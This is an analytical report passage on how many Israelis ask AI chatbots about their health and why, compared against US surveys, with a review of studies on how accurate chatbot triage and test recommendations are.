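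Few Israelis are left who have never tried a chatbot, so any further growth in health use has to come mostly from existing users who start asking about health or ask about it more often. Measuring a trend would require asking the same health question in successive years. Maccabi is well placed to do this because it repeats its survey.

### Is Israel ahead?

The table compares the main surveys. Two of the American results come from Pew Research Center and one from the polling firm Verasight.

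| Survey | Date | Sample | Base | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuta | January 2026 | Not known | Presumably all respondents | Sometimes using AI to assess one's medical condition | 54% |
| Maccabi, in Globes | October–November 2025 | 1,100 Israelis aged 20–75 | All respondents | Using AI tools to get medical information | 32% |
| Shenkar and partners, in Trabelsi Hadad | Published November 2026 | 1,226 Israeli adults | People who used AI in the past month | Using AI for answers about health | 78% |
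| Bezeq, in Wolman | Published November 2026 | 4,280 Israelis aged 13 and over | People aged 60 and over, possibly only AI users | Acting on AI's health recommendations | 44% |
| Rock Health, in HLTH | December 2025 | 8,000 US adults | All respondents | Having used an AI chatbot for health questions | 32% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | All respondents | Seeking health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
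| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 US adults | All respondents | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, frequency question | Published 2026 | 5,111 US adults | All respondents | Getting health information from chatbots at least "sometimes" | 22% |
| Pew, list of reasons | June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Chatbot users | Using a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons | 68% |
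| Verasight | June 2025 | 490 US adults | All respondents | Using an AI tool for health information in the past year | 52% |

Other surveys could be cited against an Israeli lead. Maccabi, Rock Health and KFF all asked about AI as a source of health information within about five months of each other, and each found 32%. Verasight found 52% in the United States, almost as high as Assuta's figure for Israel, although its sample was small.

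The match between Maccabi and KFF is less solid than it looks, because only 50% of Maccabi's respondents mentioned doctors, compared with 80% of KFF's, and 55% mentioned web search, compared with 68%. Israelis all have health insurance, so it is hard to believe that they consult doctors so much less than Americans do. More likely, Maccabi asked where people usually turn, while KFF asked about anything they had done in the past year.

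Maccabi's AI figure can be roughly corrected for the effect of Maccabi's question. If the question lowered that figure by the same proportion as the one for web search, a question like KFF's would have produced about 40% in Israel (32 × 68 / 55). Using the proportion for doctors instead gives about 51% (32 × 80 / 50). These estimates assume that Israelis and Americans actually use search engines and doctors equally often, so neither deserves much weight. But both are above the American 32%, and the higher one is close to Assuta's 54%.

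The surveys of AI users also suggest that if Israel is ahead, it is mostly because more Israelis use AI, and only slightly because users there are more likely to ask about their health. In Pew's June survey, about 68% of American chatbot users had at least one health-related reason for using one, compared with 78% of recent AI users in the study by Shenkar and its partners. The gap in general use is much wider, since 51% of American adults use chatbots and 88% of Israelis use ChatGPT. Multiplying the American rates gives about 35% of adults using a chatbot for health, compared with the 55% to 69% of Israelis calculated above.

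Sampling could explain some of this gap, because the online panels common in Israeli polling probably overstate AI use. But lowering the Israeli figure by about five points, as in the earlier example of people a panel misses, would still leave it well above the American figures of 32% to 35%.

A larger share of Israelis than Americans therefore probably uses AI for health, but comparing Assuta's 54% with KFF's 32% exaggerates the gap, because Assuta's "sometimes" has no time limit and KFF counted only the past year. A gap of between 5 and 20 points would fit most of these results. Putting KFF's question to a random sample of Israelis in Hebrew and Arabic would give a much firmer answer. The American surveys cannot show how Israel compares with Europe, where many countries have public health systems more like Israel's.

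## Why do people ask AI about their health?

Assuta's two published figures don't show why people use AI, and the other Israeli surveys add little. The fullest evidence comes from the US, where the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations concerned with ageing and the cost of care, surveyed adults in late 2025. They asked what people had used AI for, why, and what came of it. The main results are in West Health's press release *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026).

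### The West Health-Gallup poll

Gallup questioned 5,660 adults between October 27 and December 22, 2025. It recruited its panel at random and sent a paper questionnaire to members without regular internet access, so the poll avoids the main weakness of online panels. Gallup reported a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points.

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that about 70% of US adults had used AI for some purpose and 25% had used it for health information or advice. The 25% refers to the past 30 days, according to the Associated Press report *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026).

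Most of the poll's other figures are shares of these recent health users, but their number is unclear. Fourteen percent of them said that, because of what AI told them, they had skipped a visit to a health care provider they would otherwise have made. West Health and Gallup project this to 14 million adults. But West Health also equates the 25% with 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. To reach 14 million, there would have to be 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults.

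A table on the poll's website, West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, may explain the difference. In the table, 23% of people had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days, while the press release gives 58% of recent health users. Recent health users would then make up about 40% of the people in the table (23 / 58), and the other five topics that appear in both places give 39% to 42%. If the table covers all adults, about 40% of them had asked AI about health within a month, and the 14 million is roughly right. The 25% could then come from a more general question that didn't list topics to remind people of what they had asked. If the table covers only the 70% of adults who use AI, about 28% of adults are recent health users, and the 14 million is too high.

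The uncertainty affects the comparison with Israel. Assuta's 54% is more than twice 25%, but not so far above 40%, especially as "sometimes" has no time limit.

Gallup also counted AI tools built into web search, such as Google's summaries. Among people who used AI for health, 55% used these tools, and 61% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot, the most common choice.

Among people who had recently used AI for health, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms, 46% about the side effects of medicines, 44% about the meaning of medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes, 38% about a diagnosis or condition, and 24% about mental health. Assuta's question would mostly leave out nutrition and exercise, the most common topic, because a person who asks for a high-protein breakfast is not assessing a medical condition.

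### The reasons people give

Gallup read out no single "main reason" for people to choose. It presented a list, and respondents answered yes or no to each item.

| Reason for using AI in the past 30 days | Share of recent health users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted additional information | 71% |
| Was curious about what AI would say | 67% |
| Prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor | 59% |
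| Prefer to research on my own after seeing a doctor | 56% |
| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
| Didn't have time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
| Was too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Was unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

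The shares add up to 483%, so the average user agreed with almost five reasons. The poll shows which reasons are common, but not which ones decide whether people use AI. KFF, which asked about major reasons, also found that speed was the most common and that cost and access were much less common. West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, on the poll's website, has figures up to three percentage points higher than the press release, perhaps because it leaves out people who skipped an item.

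The five most common reasons are about wanting to know more, and sooner, than an appointment allows, so they could all apply even to someone with an excellent doctor nearby. Research after a visit is nearly as common as research before one, which suggests that many people leave with questions they didn't ask or answers they didn't understand. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama, told Swenson and Sanders that she had used AI to understand her lab results after seeing a hormone specialist. She sometimes works 70 hours a week, and she also uses AI to decide whether a health problem is worth taking time off for.

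About a fifth of users said they turned to AI because they had felt dismissed by a provider, the listed reason closest to distrust of doctors. Twice as many said they wanted help when the office was closed.

Americans' reasons vary with income and age. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. Among users aged 18 to 29, 69% did their own research before seeing a doctor, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over.

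Cost probably matters less in Israel, where everyone is insured and the charges for public care are modest, but it is still a factor. Households directly paid nearly a fifth of the 157.2 billion shekels Israel spent on health in 2025, according to *ציבורית, אבל לא בחינם* ("Public, but not free"; Hadar, 2026).

### What users say AI did for them

Forty-six percent of users said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider or asking questions. Another 22% said it had helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure.

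These percentages cover only people who use AI for health. The 22% who said it helped them catch a problem earlier would be 5% or 6% of all adults if a quarter of adults are users, and about 9% if 40% are. The questions also had no time limit, since they used the word "ever". West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* reports that 59% said AI had not helped them catch a problem earlier and 19% were not sure. On avoiding a test, 64% said no and 17% were not sure.

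Users cannot easily judge whether AI helped them notice a problem earlier or avoid an unnecessary test. To judge the first, a user would have to know when she would otherwise have noticed the problem. The claim about tests is weaker still, because a person who skips a test she needed will also believe it was unnecessary, at least until she falls ill. In a study by the health fund Clalit and Ben-Gurion University, six language models recognised unnecessary tests in most scenarios, but the researchers did not examine what happens when a patient insists on being tested (Gueta, 2026, *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, "Asking the chat whether to get tested?").

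The harms are just as hard to count, because people would not report unsafe advice that sounded sensible to them. Eleven percent said AI had given them information or advice they thought was unsafe, and another 20% were not sure.

According to West Health, 84% of people who had recently used AI for their health still saw a provider, and for many of them AI probably changed the visit more than it replaced it. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI, though he calls it "an assistant but not an expert".

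People also don't seem to need much trust in AI to ask it about their health. Among those who had recently done so, a third trusted the accuracy of its health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. Convenience and curiosity must therefore explain much of the use.

### Long waits and well-liked doctors in Israel

Israelis have good reason to want faster answers. According to the Central Bureau of Statistics' Social Survey for 2025, whose health care results were published in July 2026, more than three million people aged 20 and over saw a specialist that year, and more than a million of them waited over a month (Hadar, 2026, *One million Israelis waited over a month for specialist care, survey shows*). About 800,000 waited between one and three months, and more than 300,000 waited longer (MigNews, 2026, *Более миллиона израильтян ждали приема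 к врачу более месяца*, "More than a million Israelis waited over a month to see a doctor"). Only 37% of patients saw the specialist within two weeks.

Of those who needed a gastroenterologist, 67% waited more than two weeks. The figure was 60% for both neurologists and urologists. A patient may then have to wait for a scan. The median wait for an MRI in 2025 was 35 days from the doctor's referral, according to the Health Ministry's first national report on waiting times, as described by Israel National News. The average was 55 days because some patients waited much longer.

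Even family doctors can be hard to reach quickly. Hadar's *כך התארכו זמני ההמתנה לרופאי המשפחה* (2026) ("How waits for family doctors grew longer") describes a spot check by the news site ynet. In the city of Modi'in, the first available appointment with a Maccabi family doctor was five days away, and in one case the wait was about two and a half weeks. Clalit members in Mevaseret Zion, near Jerusalem, waited about a week. Appointments were easier to get in Haifa and Beersheba, and a check of a few towns is weak evidence about the whole country. One man told ynet that when he tried to book with a high fever and weakness all over, the first appointment was a week away. An illness like that has usually passed or become much worse within a week, so he needed to know that day whether to go to an emergency department.

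Some people pay to avoid the wait. In Israel, 1.2 million people, or 19% of those aged 20 and over, turned to private medicine. They must value a quick answer highly, and they presumably trust doctors, since they paid to see one.

The 96% satisfaction with family doctors is the other sign that distrust is not the main problem, though it may reflect only how doctors treat patients personally. Kerem (2026), in *ЦСБ: многие израильтяне ждут месяцами очереди к врачам* ("Many Israelis wait months to see doctors"), reports that 96% were satisfied with the family doctor's attitude towards patients, and that 98% said doctors and staff treated them with respect. A patient can find her doctor kind and respectful and still doubt a diagnosis, or feel that seven minutes was too short to explain it.

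Israelis tend to like their own doctors but have more doubts about the wider health system. About 1.5 million people, a quarter of the public, think the care in general hospitals is not good, and Hadar's Hebrew report on the survey mentions this alongside the long waits in its opening sentence. Among emergency department visitors, 61% were bothered by how long they waited. Slow access therefore seems a more likely reason to ask a chatbot than distrust of doctors.

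### Does waiting explain the use of AI?

Slow access to care does not appear to be the main reason people ask AI about their health. The 1.1 million people who waited more than a month for a specialist are about 17% of Israelis aged 20 and over. Even if all of them asked AI, they would account for only 17 of the 54 percentage points in Assuta's survey. Adding everyone who waited between two weeks and a month raises the share to about a third of adults, which still leaves about 20 points unexplained.

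This calculation leaves out some people who had trouble getting care. The Social Survey's waiting times cover only patients who saw a specialist, so they exclude people who gave up, as well as waits for a family doctor or a scan. Assuta's "sometimes" could also refer to a wait several years ago. Still, queues alone are unlikely to explain why more than half of Israelis asked AI about their health.

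Age differences also suggest that being at ease with a chatbot probably matters at least as much as having a reason to consult one. Older people are ill more often and so have more appointments to wait for. In the Social Survey, 20% of those aged 65 and over had been in hospital during the year, compared with 14% of those aged 20 to 44. Yet young Israelis use AI more. This comparison is not decisive, because it concerns AI use in general, and older people who use AI may ask about health more often than younger ones.

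Comparing Israel with the United States also gives evidence against poor access to care as the main cause. Many Americans have no insurance or can't afford a visit, while every Israeli resident is insured, yet a larger share of Israelis probably use AI for health. Most of that difference can be traced to more Israelis using AI at all, as the previous section showed.

Shorter waits for doctors in Israel would probably reduce some uses of AI but leave most unchanged. A woman who has to wait six weeks for a neurologist might not ask a chatbot about her headaches if she could see one tomorrow. But a man who wonders at eleven at night whether he can safely take two medicines together wants an answer within a minute, and no realistic improvement in the health system would let him reach a doctor that fast. In the West Health-Gallup poll, 71% wanted quick answers and only 16% could not access a provider,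 so cases like his seem much more common, at least in the United States.

Early access to test results may also lead people to ask AI about their health. More than a quarter of Americans who use AI for health questions told KFF that this was a major reason. An Israeli who sees an abnormal result in the health fund's app on a Thursday evening may have to wait until after the weekend to discuss it with a doctor.

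No Israeli data have been found that link AI use to waiting times or early access to test results, though a link is plausible. Even if people who wait longer use AI more, the wait may not be the reason, because illness leads to both. Someone with a bad back has a long wait for an orthopedist and also more questions than a healthy neighbor. Researchers could account for this by asking patients with similar complaints how long they had waited and whether they had asked AI in the meantime. The health funds could study the question in more detail, since they know when each result appeared in the app and when the doctor discussed it.

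In the Social Survey, 28% of residents of the northern district said their area had no urgent medical services, compared with 7% nationally. If poor access to care is a major reason people ask AI about their health, northerners should ask it more often than other Israelis of the same age whether a symptom can wait.

Whatever its size, the effect changes how one should judge the use of AI. Bob Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Axios that the question is "without it, what would you have done?" The alternative may be a web search or worry for a patient with a month to wait, but a good doctor for someone who could have seen one the same afternoon.

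### An Israeli patient who had plenty of doctors

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who has spent years studying algorithmic bias and people's reliance on technology, consulted ChatGPT even though she had no trouble reaching doctors. She described her case in October 2026 in the Israel Democracy Institute's *ChatGPT Was on My Medical Team*.

One woman had little time to decide whether to have her ovaries removed. It was not clear that anything was wrong with them, and her latest ultrasound looked slightly less worrying than the one before. But she also had to weigh her family history, her quality of life and the probabilities involved. One of Israel's leading gynecologists thought the operation was necessary. So did her sister, a senior physician in another field.

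The night after speaking to them, Shwartz Altshuler gave ChatGPT her test results. It went through the ultrasound printouts down to differences of millimetres, set out arguments for and against, and related the findings to probabilities. It simplified explanations that were too long and answered the same question a fifth time without any sign of impatience. Its assessment differed from her sister's, and Shwartz Altshuler felt lost.

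The next morning she consulted the family physician who had known her for years, then chose surgery, as the gynecologist and her sister had advised. ChatGPT's answer did not change the outcome, but it unsettled her, and she sought another medical opinion after reading it. The extra advice may have helped her make a serious and irreversible decision, or the disagreement may only have added to her anxiety. Her account doesn't show which, and perhaps she could not know herself.

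She describes making the decision in a "marketplace of trust". The ultrasound technician, the gynecologist, her sister, ChatGPT and the family physician each had a different "trust coefficient", which depended on expertise, familiarity, past experience, intimacy, availability and the interests she thought each might have. She could not combine their advice mathematically. She concludes that AI both helps a person think and changes the surroundings in which she decides, including whom she listens to and when.

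The case supports this conclusion quite well. Two items on her list, availability and familiarity, favor a chatbot whether or not its answers are right. ChatGPT was available at night, when the doctors were not, and it could draw on much of what she had told it over several years of conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question five times may also grow used to its answer, having heard the specialist's opinion only once, the day before.

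Shwartz Altshuler is not a typical patient, because she can call a sister who is a senior physician and she studies how people come to rely on machines. But her case shows that someone can trust her doctors, have quick access to them and still want to go over their advice with AI. She would presumably have counted among the 54% in Assuta's survey. It is much harder to guess whether she would have said that she trusts AI's interpretation of a diagnosis, because she took its answer seriously and then decided against it.

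Another Israeli patient had more reason to doubt his doctors. Walla's *הרופאים שלחו אותו הביתה – ChatGPT סייע להציל את חייו* (2026) ("The doctors sent him home, ChatGPT helped save his life") reports that after they sent him home, ChatGPT raised the possibility of a blood clot, which doctors at Rambam hospital in Haifa later found. News outlets rarely cover patients who go back to hospital over a clot that isn't there, so such stories can't show how often a second opinion from AI is worth having.

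## How good are the answers when ordinary people ask?

Researchers can measure the quality of AI health advice in three ways. They can grade a model's answer to a complete case written by a doctor, its reply to a patient's partial account, or what the person decides after reading the reply. The first test is the easiest to run, and many of the accuracy figures in the news come from it. But nobody has written up a case for the people in Assuta's 54%, and they have to act on the answer themselves.

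### The Oxford experiment

A team led by Andrew Bean, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested the same models on complete cases and with real people. The study came out as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions, with symptoms, a medical history and details of the patient's daily life. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

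Nearly 1,300 people in Britain took part online, most of them without medical training. They had to work out what might be wrong with the patient in the scenario and what the patient should do, such as stay at home, see a family doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Those in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine.

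When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in just over 56% of cases, compared with about 44% for people using them, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. They were worse at naming the condition, which people who used a search engine got right more than 40% of the time. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that this difference was statistically meaningful.

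Accuracy in naming the condition fell by about 60 percentage points between the model's answer to the complete case and the person's decision, while accuracy in choosing what to do fell by only about 12. Better communication could therefore have improved diagnosis much more than the choice of action. If every participant had passed on the whole scenario and followed the advice, nearly all would have named the condition, but more than four in ten would still have chosen the wrong level of care. Danielle Bitterman of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, offers a likely reason for these remaining errors. Models are trained mostly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the looser judgements that doctors learn from experience.

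The participants were also only playing patients. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Participants had the full description and could look up any detail the chatbot asked for, which real patients often can't do. But they felt no pain and had little reason to keep asking questions. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

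The experiment covered asking about symptoms and deciding where to seek care, both of which Assuta's word "assess" could include. It did not test how well a chatbot explains a lab result or a doctor's diagnosis, which seems to be what Assuta's trust question was mainly about.

### Where the information got lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes about half of the mistakes to users. That estimate is rough if it comes from the 30 conversations.

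One participant described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came. Both details were in the scenario and would probably have led the chatbot to suggest gallstones.

Two others were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and described it slightly differently. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark, quiet room.

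Bean said of this pair that "very, very small words make very big differences", and Mahdi says nobody knows why the answers diverged so much. But the missing word mattered medically, because a headache that reaches full strength suddenly is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, and only one of the two participants mentioned it. A doctor who received the other message would still have worried about the stiff neck and asked how the headache began, whereas GPT-4o gave its advice without asking. One could fairly blame the user, the model or both, so any count of whose fault the mistakes were depends on what one expects a chatbot to ask.

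The replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis.

Doctors deal with the same problem by taking a history, asking about the complaint until it is clear enough to act on. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final diagnosis. Bean likewise thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions, and users should not have to craft the perfect question.

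### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models in the Oxford experiment date from late 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out GPT-4o. A spokesperson said that the models now behind ChatGPT are much better at health questions, and according to the company's data, they are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The company is reporting on its own product, but the change is aimed at the right weakness. Better medical knowledge alone could hardly have helped, because the old models already scored 94.9% on the complete cases.

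Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with real people and 2026 models. The 34.5% therefore reflects how people did with chatbots two years ago, and the figure could be much higher today.

Hua and colleagues, most of them at Harvard and its hospitals, studied how newer models respond to a vague first message. They wrote four cases that each open with a short, harmless-sounding complaint and reveal the danger later. In one, the patient writes that she is throwing up and may have food poisoning. She mentions only in later messages that she has diabetes, has skipped her insulin and is breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment.

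On July 28, 2026, the researchers ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included advice on home care, before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. All three gave a patient with a sore calf advice for a pulled muscle before asking any question about blood clots. The patient later turned out to have swelling on one side after a long journey and to be taking hormonal contraception. When the opening message was about chest pain, all three began with warning signs and questions. The risk seems greatest when the patient thinks the problem is minor.

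The researchers then began each conversation with a short instruction telling the model to ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving advice, and to challenge risky plans such as sleeping it off. The number of conversations in which a model gave home-care advice before getting any answers fell from 9 to none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

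This demonstration used four chosen cases with one run each, so it gives no rate for ordinary use. Giving advice first is not always unsafe. In 8 of the 12 original conversations, the first reply also included at least three useful questions, and the models corrected an openly stated dangerous plan in 8 of 9 relevant cases. ChatGPT itself, which the team tried separately with the vomiting message, did ask about major medical conditions, but at the very end of a long reply, and someone who feels awful may not read that far.

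A larger test with simulated patients also found that models are weak at interviewing. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 cases chosen for their difficulty, with up to 20 turns each. The physicians got the diagnosis right in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer turns. Even the trained physicians often missed the diagnosis in these cases. Because the cases were hard, neither figure is a good guide to accuracy on common complaints such as a sore throat.

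### Do chatbots miss emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions, in January 2026, and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 written cases from 21 specialties, for which three physicians set the right level of urgency. The researchers collected 960 answers by putting each case to ChatGPT Health in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

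ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary in more than half of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. When family or friends played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

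The result for emergencies, 51.6%, drew a lot of attention, but it depends on very few cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the published data and shows that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 cases. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, with each condition presented once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma.

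The Mount Sinai test also resembled an exam. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. It could use only the information in the message and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues in Sydney gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. For the patient-style wording, a language model rewrote each case without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked every rewrite.

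| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of urgency (60 cases) | Emergencies rated too low (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by only a few points, but the share of missed emergencies tripled between the lowest and the highest result. In free text, every answer counted as a miss was still a recommendation to see a doctor within 48 hours, and usually the same day. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check her glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or she could not check them. Only the main recommendation,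 to be seen that day, was scored.

A physician reviewed a sample of 23 answers and rated 20 of them safe. The physician also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

The replication shows convincingly that 51.6% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but four cases are also too few to establish that the true rate is low. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician did the review. When the models were asked to answer with a letter, they still rated the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms too low in most runs.

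About 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, with advice such as going to the emergency department if the chest tightness returned within four hours. A doctor on the phone might give similar advice, but the patient still has to read to the end, take any measurement it calls for and judge whether the condition applies. The Oxford participants did badly at this kind of triage, so an answer that a physician rates as safe may still leave some people at home who should be in hospital. It would take a trial with real people and current models to find out how many.

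In free text, the models chose the right level of urgency in 84.7% of cases with objective data, such as lab values, and 72.6% of cases with symptoms alone. Their mistakes on cases with data were mostly too cautious, while those on symptoms alone were about evenly split between too cautious and not cautious enough. An Israeli who pastes in a blood test from the health fund's app will therefore probably get a more reliable answer than one who describes a strange feeling in the chest, although the models were tested on complete cases that somebody else had written.

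It is less clear whether triage is improving from one model to the next. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports a test of 16 older ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Instructions may matter as much as the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient must be seen. Its accuracy was 90% with this instruction and 74% without it. The 90% figure comes from a single run, and few patients would think to type such an instruction.

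### Do chatbots recommend too many tests?

Unnecessary tests can harm patients, as can missing a serious illness. Dean Ariel, a family physician at the health fund Clalit who researches medical AI, gives the example of an unnecessary MRI scan that reveals a bulging disc that was causing no symptoms. The patient now worries about it and may get treatment he doesn't need. Ariel also described to Gueta a man with two weeks of stomach pain who asks for a colonoscopy without a medical reason. The examination requires sedation and can injure the bowel.

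Ariel and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the Israeli study mentioned in the previous section, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. It drew on Choosing Wisely, a campaign that began in the United States in 2012 and now runs in more than 30 countries, including Israel. The campaign collects medical societies' recommendations on tests and treatments that doctors should avoid. The researchers picked 15 of these recommendations and wrote 225 scenarios, as Blizovsky (2026) explains on the Israeli science site Hayadan. In some scenarios, the patient didn't need the test or treatment. Matching scenarios added details that justified it, so a model that always advised against testing would do well on the first set but fail on the second.

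*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the six models correctly advised against an unnecessary test or treatment in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against a necessary one in only 0.6%.

Most of the errors came from a few topics on which doctors disagree. The models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of those about small thyroid nodules found by chance. If each of the 15 recommendations counted equally, these two would account for about 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points of error ((28.3 + 42.8) / 15), and the error rate on the other 13 would average less than 1%.

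Ariel prefers the explanation that models learned medicine from doctors' writing and so absorbed their hesitations too. In these areas, it is also less certain that the answers are errors, because some specialists dispute the recommendations they depart from. The differences between chatbots may matter more to a patient. Laban said that on identical cases, the share of responses recommending unnecessary testing ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the model. Someone with a small thyroid nodule could get opposite advice from two apps and have no way of knowing which is the outlier.

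In contrast, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), from the same month, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Both results can be right. Choosing Wisely's recommendations are public and widely discussed, so they probably appeared many times in the models' training data. A model may advise against a scan for simple back pain but still suggest four blood tests and a specialist for a vaguer complaint that such recommendations don't cover. The higher costs also don't prove waste, since some of the extra tests could be useful.

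The researchers in Israel used written scenarios in which nobody argued back. A worried patient may argue, or describe the symptoms again in more alarming terms. Ariel, speaking from experience rather than from the study, told Gueta that models have become much better at standing firm when there is a potential danger, but that one can persuade them in the end. If he is right, the 5.4% is too low for the patients who most want a test.

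### What the K Health study shows

A Tel Aviv University study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues produced one of the most favorable results for medical AI. It covered 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles, during one month in the summer of 2024. The patients were adults with common complaints, such as coughs, urinary symptoms and eye problems. Each patient first answered questions in a chat with software from the Israeli start-up K Health, which suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision on both.

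Four experienced doctors rated both sets of recommendations. They scored the AI and the physician equally in 68% of visits, the AI higher in 21% and the physician higher in 11%. Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* reports that they rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal and 2.8% as potentially harmful, compared with 67% and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions. The AI followed guidelines more strictly, for example by not recommending antibiotics for a viral infection, and made fuller use of the medical record.

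We can learn little about ChatGPT from this result, because K Health's system works quite differently. According to Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations*, the system asks about 25 questions in five minutes. Its developers first trained it on the records of two million patients of an Israeli health fund, and it covers 220 common conditions. At the clinic it could also use the patient's medical record. A person who types two sentences into a chatbot provides far less information. K Health's patients only answer questions, so they don't have to guess which details matter, as the Oxford participants did.

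The system also makes no suggestion when its confidence is low, which happened in about one case in five. The comparison therefore covers only visits in which its confidence was high, and these were probably easier than average for both the physicians and the AI.

K Health funded the study, which is a reason for caution, although the university discloses this and the raters were doctors working from the full record of each visit. Another weakness is that the physicians could read the AI's suggestions before deciding, and the researchers do not know which of them did. Physicians who followed good suggestions would have scored higher, making the AI's lead look smaller. The study also compared recommendations, not patient outcomes.

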